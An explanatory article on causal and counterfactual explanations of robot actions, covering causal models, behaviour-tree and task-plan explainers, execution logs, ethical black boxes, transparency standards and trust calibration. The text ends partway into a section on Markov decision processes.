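# Causal and counterfactual explanations of robot actions, and what they contribute to trust

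## What a causal explanation of a robot's action is

A causal explanation of a robot's action is an account of what made the robot act as it did and what would have had to be different for it to act otherwise. Suppose a delivery robot stops in a hospital corridor and a nurse asks why. One answer is that its laser scanner detected a trolley 40 centimetres ahead, and its program stops the wheels when anything is closer than 50 centimetres. She can then work out that the robot would have kept going if the trolley had been at least 50 centimetres away, or if an engineer had set the limit at 30. Engineers use these explanations to find faults, investigators use them after accidents, and people who share a building with a robot use them to guess what it will do next.

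The philosopher David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) cite this definition in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, their review of robots that explain themselves. In *The relevance of causation in robotics*, Hellström (2021) reports that explanations of robot actions are causal in most cases and maybe in all. He also found that roboticists rarely mentioned causation, even in work that depends on it, such as planning. Much of the newer interest in causal explanations comes from a hope that people will trust robots that can explain themselves. It is harder to establish whether a true causal explanation gives anyone good reason to depend on a robot.

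### Design and surroundings

Most robots run a loop. Sensors take measurements, a program uses them to estimate what is around the robot and picks an action, and motors carry the action out. The action changes the surroundings, and the sensors measure again. Hellström draws this loop as causal arrows between a robot, a human and the rest of the world, each of which acts on the others. In one of his examples, a robot drives against a door, the door swings open, and the people in the room turn towards it. The robot's program need not include this reaction, which comes from how people behave.

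A robot's actions depend on its program and its surroundings. A delivery robot that crosses an empty corridor in a minute will stop and start all the way down a crowded one, even with the same program. With a different program, the robot may steer round a trolley in the crowded corridor without stopping. An explanation that covers only the program ("it stops for obstacles") fits every stop the robot has ever made, so it doesn't explain why the robot stopped here. One that covers only the surroundings ("there was a trolley") doesn't explain why the trolley made the robot stop.

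A robot's program responds to sensor readings, which can be wrong. If the scanner misses a glass door, the door doesn't influence the decision to drive on, although it affects what happens next. An explanation of the action therefore has to include how the robot represented its surroundings, which may differ from what was there.

### A robot that greets people

A small example makes the remaining concepts easier to define. Love, Andriella and Alenyà, in *What Would I Do If...?*, describe a robot that stood in the entrance hall of a university building and tried to draw passers-by into an interaction. A camera with depth sensing feeds a program that detects each visible person's body pose and attaches a confidence value to each detection. The program also estimates how far away each person is and how directly person and robot face each other, and combines these into an engagement value. Then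 it computes, for every person X,

score(X) = detection confidence(X) × engagement(X).

If the highest score is above a set threshold, the robot looks at that person with a happy expression, waves and says something short, such as "Hi". If nobody's score is high enough, it looks straight ahead with a neutral expression, makes idle gestures and speaks to no one in particular. If it detects nobody, it does nothing.

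*Towards Explainable Proactive Robot Interactions for Groups of People in Unstructured Environments* (2024), an earlier paper on the system by the same three authors, defines engagement as the mutual gaze score divided by the distance, capped at 1. The gaze score is 1 when the two face each other squarely and 0 when one has their back to the other.

In an invented example, the threshold is 0.3 and distance is measured in metres. Anna stands 2 metres away and faces the robot, so her gaze score is 1 and her engagement is 0.5. With a detection confidence of 0.9, she scores 0.45. Ben stands 1 metre away but has half turned to leave, so his gaze score is 0.3 and his engagement is 0.3. With the same confidence he scores 0.27, so the robot greets Anna.

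### Causal model, intervention, counterfactual

A causal model consists of variables, arrows that show which variables directly affect which, and a rule for computing each variable's value from its direct causes. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) write the rule as a function of the direct causes plus a noise term that stands for every influence from outside the model. The greeting robot's model has four variables for each person and gains another four when someone else walks in. Arrows run from distance and mutual gaze to engagement, and from engagement and detection confidence to the decision.

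The arrows left out of a causal graph matter as much as those included, because each missing arrow is an assumption that one variable does not directly affect another. The greeting robot's graph has no arrow from distance to detection confidence. But detection may be less certain when a person is far away, and then stepping back would lower the score through confidence as well as engagement. The graph also has no arrows from one person to another, although people in a hall do look where others are looking. Love and colleagues concede in the earlier paper that their model did not capture the full dynamics of the scene, and list the links between confidence and the other variables among the omissions.

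A causal model can usefully be split by where its rules come from. The design model contains the rules that come from the robot's program and hardware, and the environment model covers how the things and people around the robot affect one another and respond to it. Nearly everything in the greeting robot's graph belongs to the design model: the engagement formula, the multiplication, the choice of the highest score, and the threshold. The graph includes the surroundings only as starting values for where each person stands and which way they face, and it has no rule for what people do once the robot waves.

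An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x regardless of its usual causes, then updates the variables that causally depend on it. Under do(Anna's distance = 4), her engagement falls to 0.25 and her score to about 0.23. Ben now has the highest score in the hall, but his 0.27 is below the threshold, so the robot greets no one in particular. Anna's distance therefore made a difference to whether the robot greeted her. It would have greeted Ben instead under do(Ben's gaze score = 1), which raises his score to 0.9.

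Effects run only forwards along the arrows. Under do(Anna's engagement = 0.25), the robot makes the same choice as before, but Anna is still standing 2 metres away, because setting her engagement does not change its causes. By contrast, someone who simply read the value 0.25 off a screen would rightly conclude that she had stepped back or turned her head.

A counterfactual states what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, the counterfactual "If Anna had stood 4 metres away, the robot would have greeted no one in particular" is true in this model. It holds fixed everything about that moment that her distance does not affect, including Ben, his half-turned back and the camera's confidence scores for both of them.

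Counterfactuals fit one of the main philosophical views of causation, on which a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect. This view has known trouble cases, such as the firing squad of ten soldiers that Hellström cites. The victim would have died even if any one of them had held fire, so no single soldier made the difference. The same problem arises with robots. Suppose Carla is alone in the hall, 5 metres from the robot, with a gaze score of 0.1, and the robot does not greet her. If she were 1 metre away, her overall score would be 0.09, and if she faced the robot from where she stands, it would be 0.18. Neither score is enough for a greeting, but making both changes would raise it to 0.9, and the robot would greet her. Neither her distance nor her gaze made the difference on its own, though it would be odd to conclude that neither had anything to do with the robot's decision.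 An honest counterfactual explanation therefore has to change both at once.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who worked out much of the mathematics of causal models, sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them. The table applies these levels to the greeting robot, where x is a person's distance and y is whether the robot greets them.

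| Level | Notation | A question about the greeting robot |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | P(y \| x) | Of the visitors who stand within a metre, what share does the robot greet? |
| Doing | P(y \| do(x)) | What share would it greet if a steward placed visitors at one metre? |
| Imagining | P(y_x \| x′, y′) | Dora stood 4 metres away and got no greeting. Would she have got one at one metre? |

Counting past greetings can answer the seeing question, but Pearl's point is that no amount of passive observation alone can answer the doing question. Visitors who are curious about the robot both walk up to it and look at it, so the record of greetings mixes the effect of standing close with the effect of looking. Curiosity is what statisticians call a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together. A steward who picked visitors at random and stood them at one metre would break the link between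 curiosity and distance, and would probably see the robot greet a smaller share of them.

The steward's experiment yields an average, so it does not settle Dora's case either. Hellström describes a medicine that makes all men healthier and all women sicker. A trial with equal numbers of each could find an average effect of zero, although the medicine affected every patient. Whether Dora would have got a greeting depends on where she was looking at that moment and who else was in the hall. Explanations of actions nearly always concern single cases like hers, and Hellström suspects that for robots the individual case matters more than the population.

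Pearl observes that nobody can rerun a drug trial on the treated patients to see how they would have fared without the drug. But an engineer who has Dora's program and recorded inputs can rerun its decision with only the distance changed. She cannot rerun Dora's physical movements, or the responses of people who might have stepped aside to let it through. Counterfactuals about a robot's design therefore tend to be better supported than counterfactuals about how its surroundings would have responded.

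Marfil and colleagues apply the three levels to robots in general. They place tasks such as estimating the chance of a collision from laser readings at the level of seeing. They place the question "Why am I going to do it?" at the level of doing, since a robot with a plan can answer by naming the goal that the action serves. They place "Why did I do this instead of that?" at the level of imagining, because the answer has to compare what happened with something that did not. Their table of typical explanation methods lists six at the level of doing and three at the level of imagining.

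### Why correlation does not suffice

An experiment with a real robot arm shows how an explanation can fit every record and still be false. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) further trained π0, a neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction to arm movements, on two sets of demonstrations. In one set, the camera was always at viewpoint A and the instruction was always C, while in the other, the camera was at viewpoint B and the instruction was D.

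An observer who watches the arm only in those two arrangements sees it do C whenever someone gives instruction C, and D whenever someone gives instruction D. Her observations fit both "it did C because I told it to" and "it did C because the camera was at A". More observations of the same kind can't distinguish between these explanations, because the instruction and the viewpoint always change together.

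Xing and colleagues tested whether a robot arm was acting on its instruction or on the camera viewpoint, which had predicted the task in the training demonstrations. When they kept the camera at the viewpoint paired with one task and gave the instruction for another, the arm carried out the task that matched the viewpoint. Across the swapped pairings, it did the right task only 20 per cent of the time. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, so that the viewpoint no longer predicted the task. Success on the swapped pairings rose to 75 per cent, and the arm's tendency to act on the viewpoint, which human raters had put at 0.6, fell to zero. These were small tests with one arm, but the difference is large, and the researchers found the same pattern in simulation with several models.

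Researchers call the link between viewpoint and task "spurious" because the camera's position has no bearing on which object a person wants moved. The word can mislead anyone who wants to explain the robot, because the link is a largely correct account of how this arm behaved. The viewpoint did steer the movement, so a faithful explanation, meaning one that gives what really determined the action, would have to say so, even if it makes the robot look foolish.

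Engineers looking for the causes of a failure can also mistake something that contributed to it for the cause of the robot's action. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a test in which a robot had to take a book from a shelf while another book lay on top of it. The robot often pulled the book out horizontally, which made the upper book fall, and it succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. A diagnostic method that compared failed with successful states appeared to identify the stacked book as the cause. The stacked book helps explain why something fell, but the robot pulled sideways because of the white background, which had appeared more often with horizontal pulling in the training demonstrations. Another method, which traced the failures to those demonstrations and rebalanced the training data accordingly, raised the success rate to 84 per cent.

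### Trust, reliance and what a robot is meant to do

Love and colleagues, in the earlier paper, give better trust as one reason for building robots that can explain their decisions, as do many others. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) points out that researchers disagree on what trust in a robot is. One common definition it gives is a willingness to accept vulnerability to another's actions because one expects good of them. Under Lee and See's 2004 definition, quoted in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), trust is a person's attitude that the robot will do what is needed of it when the outcome is uncertain and matters.

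Reliance means acting in a way that depends on the robot, whatever one's attitude to it. A nurse who doubts the delivery robot but has no porter to send relies on it without trusting it, while a visitor may trust the same robot and never need to use it. Trustworthiness is the robot's actual fitness to be relied on for a given task, so the same robot can be trustworthy for carrying linen but not for carrying blood samples.

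An explanation changes what a person believes about a robot but doesn't change the robot, so an increase in trust doesn't show that the explanation helped. Someone who learns that the arm was guided by the camera's position ought to trust it less and stop relying on it wherever the camera might move. A better aim is calibrated reliance, which means relying on the robot where it is dependable and not elsewhere. Lee and See list three bases for trust: performance, process (how the system operates) and purpose (why it was designed). A causal explanation bears most directly on process. It can also bear on performance by showing in which conditions a good record should continue, but it reveals little about purpose unless someone has recorded it.

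The robot should be dependable at what it is meant to do, which can mean at least three things: what the specification requires, what the designer wanted, or what the user needs.

The greeting robot is specified to greet the person with the highest gaze score above the threshold. Its designers wanted something less exact, a robot that could tell whether people were open to an interaction and approach them suitably, and they used gaze as a stand-in for willingness to talk. Suppose a blind visitor comes into the hall hoping that someone will tell her where the lift is. She does not turn towards the robot, so her gaze score stays low and the robot does not greet her. The robot has met its specification but failed both her and its designers. It also meets its specification when it waves to a student who is late for an exam and looks up at a clock behind it.

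"The robot did not greet you because you were not facing it" is a true causal explanation of what happened to the blind visitor, whether or not the designers meant the robot to ignore everyone who looks away. An engineer can check the program against the specification line by line, but she has to ask the designers whether the specification matches what they wanted. Someone also has to ask the visitor what they needed.

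## Choosing the question and keeping the record needed to answer it

People ask about a robot's actions because they have something to do next, and which answer helps them depends on what that is. A visitor who finds the delivery robot blocking a hospital corridor needs to know whether it will move and whether he can make it move. The nurse who sends it out needs to predict where it will stop tomorrow. An engineer needs to find the line of code or the sensor to change. An accident investigator has to establish what happened, perhaps months later, from evidence that other people can check.

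*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft of a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from IEEE, an international association of engineers. The draft names five groups to whom a system should be transparent: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. The user of a care robot may want to ask it why it did something, or what it would do if she fell. The public should be able to tell that the machine is a machine, and then learn what it records about them. Certifiers need evidence of how the maker tested the robot and, at stricter levels, its source code. Investigators need a record of events before and during the accident and, ideally, of the robot's internal decision process. The groups do not include designers and operators, who are meant to apply the standard.

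Some people need an explanation immediately. *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) describes a fight near Los Angeles that broke out beside a robot that patrolled a public boardwalk and told people not to litter. A distressed bystander pressed the robot's buttons to try to reach the police, but the buttons did not call them, and the robot continued its patrol. A one-sentence explanation of the robot's purpose, given immediately, would have let her look for help elsewhere. A full software audit a week later would have been useless to her, though an investigator might want one.

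### What, how and why

Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, use the example of a household robot to distinguish types of questions. Its owner asks for a cold fizzy drink, and the robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. If the owner asks "What are you doing?", the robot can answer that it is fetching a drink from the pantry. If he asks "How will that work?", since drinks in the pantry are warm, it can answer that it will add ice. If he asks "Why the pantry?", the robot can give the history behind its action ("how come?") by saying that his younger brother drank the cold one this morning, or its goal ("what for?") by saying that he will then have a cold drink when he goes out later.

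On their account, a why-question arises when the robot's plan differs from the plan the person expected. Someone who knew the refrigerator was empty would expect the robot to go to the pantry, so they would not ask why it did.

Why-questions also differ in what they compare. "Why A rather than B?" compares what happened with something that did not, while "Why A then but B now?" compares two real events. For example, an engineer might ask why a delivery robot steered round a trolley on Monday but stopped for one on Thursday. The second kind of question is often easier for her to answer, because if the program involves no chance, some difference between the two days must explain the change. She can start by listing differences, such as Wednesday's software update or a trolley that stood further out.

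"Why did it fail?" covers several cases that need different repairs. A robot that drops a cup may have lost its grip, or it may have let go on purpose because it wrongly believed someone had told it to. Arnold and colleagues point out that no one can tell these cases apart without knowing what the robot was trying to do.

### Causes, purposes and norms

Arnold and colleagues argue that an explanation of a social robot's action must be accurate along three lines: causal, purposive and justificatory. The last concerns norms, meaning the rules of acceptable conduct that the robot takes into account. They mention a robot that is low on power and stays where it is because a child is blocking its charging station. Filling in the details, one can explain that single act in all three ways:

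- Causal: the robot detected the child in its path, and its program does not let it drive at a person. With a clear path it would have driven to the charger.
- Purposive: it was trying to recharge, and it will go on trying once the child has left.
- Justificatory: its rule against endangering people outranks its rule about keeping the battery charged.

The causal answer lets a parent solve the problem by moving the child. She learns from the purposive answer that the robot is about to drive to that spot, and the justificatory answer gives her something to approve of or object to. Without any of these answers, she would see only that the robot had failed to recharge.

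The purpose, cause and norm in an explanation must all be true of how the robot works, and the norm is the easiest to fake. A robot can say "I was just trying to help" even if nothing in its program represents helping, and Arnold and colleagues call such explanations crass and manipulative. They also describe a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that waited for a crossing light on the dropped kerb, leaving a student in a wheelchair stuck in the road. The robot had a purpose (to cross) and a cause for standing there (the light). On their account it had no concept of blocking someone, so an honest explanation would have had to admit that its decision involved no norm against doing so. Reporting the norms behind an action also does not by itself show that the action was right.

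They support the three lines with examples and did not test their case on people. They accept that some robots need less, such as a Mars rover whose engineers already understand its design. The argument is strongest for robots among strangers, who judge a robot blocking their way much as they would judge a person doing the same.

### From a spoken question to a formal one

A program cannot look for an answer until someone has turned the question into a statement about variables. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, write a contrastive question as why(A, B), where A is the fact (what happened) and B is the foil (the alternative that did not). Both must concern the same variable or variables, and they cannot both be true. In their example, a robot shows a user a sequence of symbols to repeat from memory. After a wrong answer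 the robot ends the exercise, and a caregiver asks why it did that rather than show the sequence again. With k as the moment of the decision, the question becomes

why(decision = EndTask at time k, decision = RepeatSequence at time k).

The robot can then reply that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower. How a program searches for that reply is a separate problem. The same notation covers questions about whether part of the program ran, whether it succeeded, and why a variable had its value.

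The caregiver named her foil, but most people don't. Suppose the greeting robot picks Anna over Ben, and Ben asks, "Why did you greet her?" If the robot takes the foil to be greeting nobody, it will answer that Anna stood close enough, and that it would not have greeted her at 4 metres. That is true, but Ben wanted to know why the robot didn't greet him instead. To explain that, the robot should say that he was not facing it, and that it would have greeted him if he had been. An engineer who thinks the robot greets too many people might ask the same question and need the first answer.

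According to Sakai and Nagai, the robot has to estimate what the person expected, which they consider very difficult to do comprehensively. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Robot Decisions and Beliefs*, still list converting free speech into formal contrastive questions as future work. They report that a language model chose the right explanation module for a question in 99.4 per cent of cases in a home-assistance setting, but a question sent to the right module can still contain the wrong foil.

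Arnold and colleagues avoid part of the problem by having the program choose the alternative. In their simulated shop, a robot can afford a pair of glasses or a watch but not both. One rule requires it to leave with everything, or as much as it can, and a more important rule forbids it to leave with anything unpaid. It buys the glasses. When someone asks why it did not leave with everything, the program finds the way of doing so that violates the robot's rules least, which is to buy the watch and steal the glasses. The robot replies that this would have broken more important rules, and gives details if the person asks further. The reply explains both what caused the choice and which norms justified it, because the planner chose by comparing those same rules.

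The method's planner picks arbitrarily between equally good plans, so someone who asks why the robot bought the glasses and not the watch can learn only that the watch would have been no better. The system also assumes that nothing happens by chance and that the robot knows its world perfectly, and it accepts only questions in set forms. A robot in a hospital would also need a simpler safeguard, stating the foil in its answer ("I greeted Anna rather than nobody because…"), so that Ben would notice the misunderstanding and could ask again.

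### What the record must hold

The caregiver may ask her question a day later, when the frustration level has changed. Love and colleagues therefore have the robot keep an execution log, a chronological record of the run. Their robots use behaviour trees, which are control programs arranged as branches that the robot tries in a fixed order. The log records every change in the variables that describe the situation. Each time a part of the tree runs, the log also records the action chosen and whether that part succeeded, failed or was still running. To answer a question about time k, the method starts from the first stored values and replays the changes up to k. If the caregiver then asks why the frustration level was 0.8, the method looks further back in the same log.

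Different questions need different entries.

| Question | What the log must hold |
|---|---|
| What is it doing, and how? | The current action, its target and the remaining steps of the plan |
| Why A rather than B? | The values the program used, the decision, the time, and the software version and settings |
| Why A then but B now? | All of that for both occasions |
| Why did it fail? | The movement the program commanded, the movement the sensors measured, and the outcome of each step |

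It is easy to forget to record the software version. Suppose the delivery robot stopped on Monday for a trolley 40 centimetres away because it was set to stop for anything within 50, and on Wednesday an engineer lowered that limit to 30. If the log holds only the distance and the stop, anyone who reruns the case on Thursday with the new limit will find that the robot should have driven on, and may look for a sensor fault that never existed.

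Engineers would like to record nearly everything. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls for recording sensor data, ideally without loss, along with the state of the behaviour program, its parameters and the controller's variables over time. This is because supervising a live robot takes so much attention that people have to study afterwards what happened.

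### Recorders, standards and law

An investigator needs a record that survives the accident and has the same format across robots from different makers. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) took up the proposal but left open what the device should record, how often, over what period, and how to protect people's privacy.

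*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a draft open standard. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot. Entries can include motor commands and actual motor positions, sensor values, camera stills, sound clips, spoken or typed commands, and a decision code with a reason, such as "obstacle detected". A separate field holds the robot's own clock time in case it differs from the recorder's.

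The draft would support some investigations better than others. Only the robot's time and a checksum are compulsory among the fields for operational data, so a recorder could comply without storing any decisions. The draft has an optional field for the robot's version number (4 in the example, for a NAO humanoid) but none for the version of the control software, although makers may define their own fields. It suggests recording data from motors and short-range sensors every two seconds. A robot moving at one metre a second covers two metres in that time, so the recorder may miss the reading that made the robot swerve. New entries overwrite the oldest once the memory is full, so a recorder with room for 400 entries at that rate would hold about the last 13 minutes. The draft contains no privacy rules, although its fields allow for pictures and sound of people nearby.

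Winfield and colleagues hope that the recorder will also help robots answer users' why-questions. As they note, a robot that reads its own recorder breaks the one-way rule, so a designer who wants both the rule and the answers may prefer two separate logs. *AUDITA* (2026) presents a successor to the recorder for systems in which agents belonging to several parties act together. Its record is meant to support both blame-free inquiries into how an accident happened and claims about who contributed to it and how much.

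The IEEE standard covers what people can find out, including through recording. IEEE (2022) lists the finished version, IEEE 7001-2021, as active. In the draft that Winfield and colleagues describe, each of the five groups has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5, so a robot can score well for investigators and badly for bystanders. Under that draft, an assessor checks whether the robot demonstrably has the property that a level requires. The first level requires what well-designed systems already offer or could easily add, while some higher levels depended on research still under way. The standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract adopts it.

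Two EU regulations will make some recording compulsory, though neither duty applied yet in October 2026. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines that have at least partly self-evolving behaviour or logic and work with varying levels of autonomy. Their software-based safety systems must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions, and those data must remain available for a year. For machinery more generally, a log of the safety software versions uploaded after the sale must remain available for five years. Both records are required only to show a national authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine conforms to the rules. The AI Act (2024/1689) requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, but its rules for these systems take effect later than the Machinery Regulation. Neither duty requires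 a log complete enough to rerun a decision or gives the visitor in the corridor a right to an answer.

Investigators may be unable to obtain even a good log. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers AI systems in general, finds that investigators without full access to a system often depend on the provider's voluntary cooperation to obtain its records. It calls for durable logs and for software versions that an outsider can verify. Without either, an investigator may be testing a different program from the one that was running when the robot acted.

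## Turning the robot's design into a causal model

A delivery robot's log can show that its scanner read 40 centimetres and that its wheels then stopped. To show that the stop depended on the reading, an engineer also needs the rules that lead from readings to actions. The control program already contains these rules, but she has to rewrite them as the variables, arrows and functions of a causal model. How much work that takes depends on how the program is organised.

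### How a behaviour tree runs

Behaviour trees are the easiest case, because the tree's structure already determines much of what can affect what. At regular intervals, the robot sends a signal called a tick to the root, the node at the top of the tree. The root passes the tick down to its children, starting from the left. At the bottom are the leaves. Condition leaves check whether something is true, and action leaves carry out commands. Every node that receives a tick returns Success, Failure or Running to its parent, except that conditions never return Running.

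The nodes above the leaves control which children get a tick. Love and colleagues model the two basic types:

- A sequence ticks its children in order for as long as they succeed, and succeeds only if they all do.
- A fallback ticks its children in order for as long as they fail, and fails only if they all do.

Suppose the delivery robot runs this tree:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── PathClear?
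│   └── Drive
└── AskForRoom
```

PathClear? is a condition that succeeds if the scanner reads at least 50 centimetres. Drive sets the speed, which is slow for fragile loads. AskForRoom makes a spoken request by day and flashes a light at night. The robot therefore drives if it can and asks for room if it can't. The leaves are invented, but Love and colleagues work through a tree of the same shape.

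### Building the graph by hand

Their method gives every node two variables. E is true if the node ran during the tick, and r is what the node returned, or a fourth value, Invalid, if it did not run. An action leaf gets a third variable, d, for the action it chose. Having both d and r distinguishes what the robot decided from whether it managed to do it, since Drive might choose the slow speed and then fail because a wheel has jammed. The example tree has five nodes, two of them action leaves, so it needs 5 × 2 + 2 = 12 variables.

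The type of node and its place in the tree determine the arrows and the functions.

| Variable | Its direct causes | Its value |
|---|---|---|
| E of the root | None | Always true |
| E of a first child | E of the parent | The same as the parent's |
| E of a later child | r of the sibling just to its left | Under a sequence, true if that sibling succeeded; under a fallback, true if it failed |
| d of an action leaf | Its own E and the leaf's inputs | Empty if the leaf did not run, otherwise what its code chooses |
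| r of a leaf | Its own E, its inputs and, for an action, its own d | Invalid if the leaf did not run, otherwise what its code returns |
| r of a sequence | Its own E and its children's r | Invalid if it did not run, Success if all its children succeeded, otherwise the result of the first that did not |
| r of a fallback | Its own E and its children's r | Invalid if it did not run, Failure if all its children failed, otherwise the result of the first that did not |

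Excluding the inputs, the model has 17 arrows. Each of the five nodes has an arrow from E to r. The two action leaves each have two more, from E to d and from d to r. Four arrows carry results upwards, from PathClear? and Drive to Sequence, and from Sequence and AskForRoom to Fallback. The last four determine what runs. They go from Fallback's E to Sequence's E, from Sequence's E to PathClear?'s E, from PathClear?'s result to Drive's E, and from Sequence's result to AskForRoom's E.

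Drive can't run unless Sequence does, but the model has no arrow from Sequence's E to Drive's E because PathClear? already accounts for this dependence. If Sequence doesn't run, PathClear? doesn't run either and returns Invalid, and Drive runs only after PathClear? returns Success.

The inputs come next, with arrows from the scanner reading to PathClear?'s result, and from the type of load and the time of day to the choices and results of the two action leaves. Each action leaf also has arrows to whatever it changes, such as the robot's position. If a leaf both reads and changes a variable, the graph has two copies of that variable, one for before the change and one for after, because this kind of causal graph can't contain loops.

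Suppose the robot is carrying a fragile load at night and its scanner detects the trolley 40 centimetres ahead. The middle column below follows from the table of rules, and the last column repeats the calculation with the reading set to 60.

| | Reading of 40 cm | do(reading = 60 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| PathClear? | Returns Failure | Returns Success |
| Drive | Does not run | Chooses slow, returns Running |
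| Sequence | Returns Failure | Returns Running |
| AskForRoom | Flashes the light, returns Success | Does not run |
| Fallback | Returns Success | Returns Running |

The reading therefore determined whether the robot drove or asked for room. The graph also contains causes that only an engineer would care about, such as PathClear? failing. The whole tree returned Success on a tick when the robot didn't move, because a fallback node succeeds if any of its children succeeds. Someone who judged the robot's deliveries by the root's result would be badly misled.

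The graph grows quickly. For the memory exercise described in the previous section, Love and colleagues used a tree with 33 nodes, plus 26 variables for the task and the user. Their program turned these into a causal model with 177 variables and 406 arrows.

### What earlier explainers of behaviour trees left out

Programs could already answer some questions about behaviour trees without a causal model. Love and colleagues trace this work to Zhao Han and others, who in 2021 published algorithms that take answers directly from the tree. The robot answers "What are you doing?" by naming the node that is running. It explains its goal by describing the tree or the relevant part of it, and explains why it is doing something by naming a node higher up. Later researchers enabled robots to answer "What will you do next if this succeeds?" and to warn of future failures when one of their assumptions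 no longer holds. Petter Ögren and Jens Alfredson used trees built backwards from goals, so that explanations could also mention an action's preconditions.

If the delivery robot is driving and someone asks why, Han's method would give Sequence, the node directly above Drive, as the reason. The causal model gives that reason too, and adds that PathClear? succeeded because the reading was high enough. The larger gain is that the causal model can answer more kinds of questions. According to Love and colleagues, the earlier methods could not explain why something did not happen, why a leaf chose one action over another, or why a variable had its value. Language models can respond to all of these questions, but their answers are not guaranteed to match the tree's logic.

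### What the engineer must add, and what stays hidden

The program can read the tree's structure automatically. For each leaf, the engineer has to list the variables it reads, the variables it can change and the actions it can choose. She also supplies what is known about how the variables outside the tree affect one another. She does not have to write a function for any leaf, because the method can run the leaf's own code on altered inputs to get the outputs.

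As with the greeting robot, this works better for decisions than for physical results. She needs a simulator or another trip down the corridor to find out whether Drive would have succeeded with a heavier load. Love and colleagues worked in simulation, where questions about decisions and physical results are equally easy to answer.

A mistake in the lists removes explanations without warning. If the engineer forgets that Drive changes the robot's position, the graph has no arrow from Drive to position, and no answer about where the robot is will mention Drive. She could avoid such omissions by connecting every leaf to every variable, but then the program has far more possible causes to search.

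Leaf code must also return the same result each time it gets the same inputs, so the method can't yet handle leaves that involve chance. It doesn't cover parallel nodes, which run several children at once, or decorators, which modify a child's behaviour or result, for example by retrying it after a failure. Love and colleagues consider the inability to handle chance their biggest limitation, which seems right for physical robots, because their grippers slip and their sensors are noisy.

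No explanation can go deeper than the leaves and their listed variables. If a motor overheats and Drive fails, the graph shows that Drive ran, chose a speed and returned Failure. No counterfactual will involve heat unless motor temperature is among Drive's inputs. An engineer may still notice that something is missing by rerunning the case in simulation with the logged inputs. If Drive succeeds there, either the cause lies outside the model or the simulator is faulty.

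### Task plans

Before they act, some robots use a program called a task planner to search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. The planner needs a description of each action's preconditions (the facts that must hold before it) and effects (the facts it makes true or false). The resulting plan has a simple causal structure, in which a fact is true at a given step if an action made it true, or if it was already true and nothing has changed it since.

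Many programs that explain plans use causal links. A link (A, e, B) means that action A makes fact e true, that e is a precondition of action B, and that no action in between makes e false. To find the links, a program searches backward through the plan from each precondition for the nearest action that produced it. The robot can then say that it did A to achieve e, which enables B. For example, it turns on the coffee machine so that the machine is ready, which enables it to press the brew button.

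Lindner and Olz, in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, show how explanations based on causal links can go wrong. A robot has to serve a cola from the fridge and make sure there is still one in the fridge afterwards. The fridge holds only one, so the robot can refill it only when it is empty. Serving the cola empties the fridge, which is a precondition of refilling it, so there is a causal link between the two actions. With the usual template, the explanation is that the robot served the cola in order to refill the fridge, which gets the purpose backwards even though each causal step is correct.

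In another of their cases, a robot passes too close to someone and apologises, because its goal rules out any breach of personal space that it has not made up for. The apology has no preconditions, since a robot can apologise at any time, so no causal link joins the close pass to the apology. The model therefore can't produce the obvious explanation, that the robot apologised because it passed too close.

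Lindner and Olz address this with a counterfactual test, in which they suppose that a fact that held just before an action had been false. If some or all of the later steps would then have reached the goal without that action, the fact made the action necessary, and they call it a demander. A precondition that fails this test only made the action possible, and they call it a proper enabler. The empty fridge was a demander of the refill, because with a cola still inside there would have been nothing to do. The breach of personal space was a demander of the apology, although it was not a precondition of it.

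The test's result also depends on the robot's goal. Suppose a robot carries a chair from an office into a hallway. The chair's presence in the office only enabled the move if the goal was to have the chair in the hallway, but it demanded the move if the goal was to get the chair out of the office. The robot makes the same movements either way, so nobody could tell from the movements alone which explanation is right.

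This precision takes computing time. Causal links are quick to find, but Lindner and Olz prove that deciding whether a fact is a demander is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast for every long plan. On a real robot with a three-step plan, the analysis took 120 milliseconds. Lindner and Olz leave two problems unsolved. If serving coffee and serving water both meet the goal of having served a drink, the plan doesn't show which one was meant to meet it. Skipping steps to shorten an explanation can also produce nonsense, such as "Serving cola achieves there being cola in the fridge."

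The engineer has to supply the preconditions, the effects, the starting state and the goal, and a small mistake in these can change the plan. In the demonstration, the robot asks someone to open a door, drives through and asks someone to close it again. But the printed description of the driving action does not require the door to be open, so a planner that used it would produce a one-step plan that sends the robot at the closed door. The links also can't explain why the planner chose this plan over another that reaches the same goal. Nor can they explain why a step failed, because the description treats every action as one that works.

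### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process can model actions that may fail. It consists of the states a robot can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward, a number that rates how good an outcome is. Solving it produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, chosen to maximize expected reward over time.

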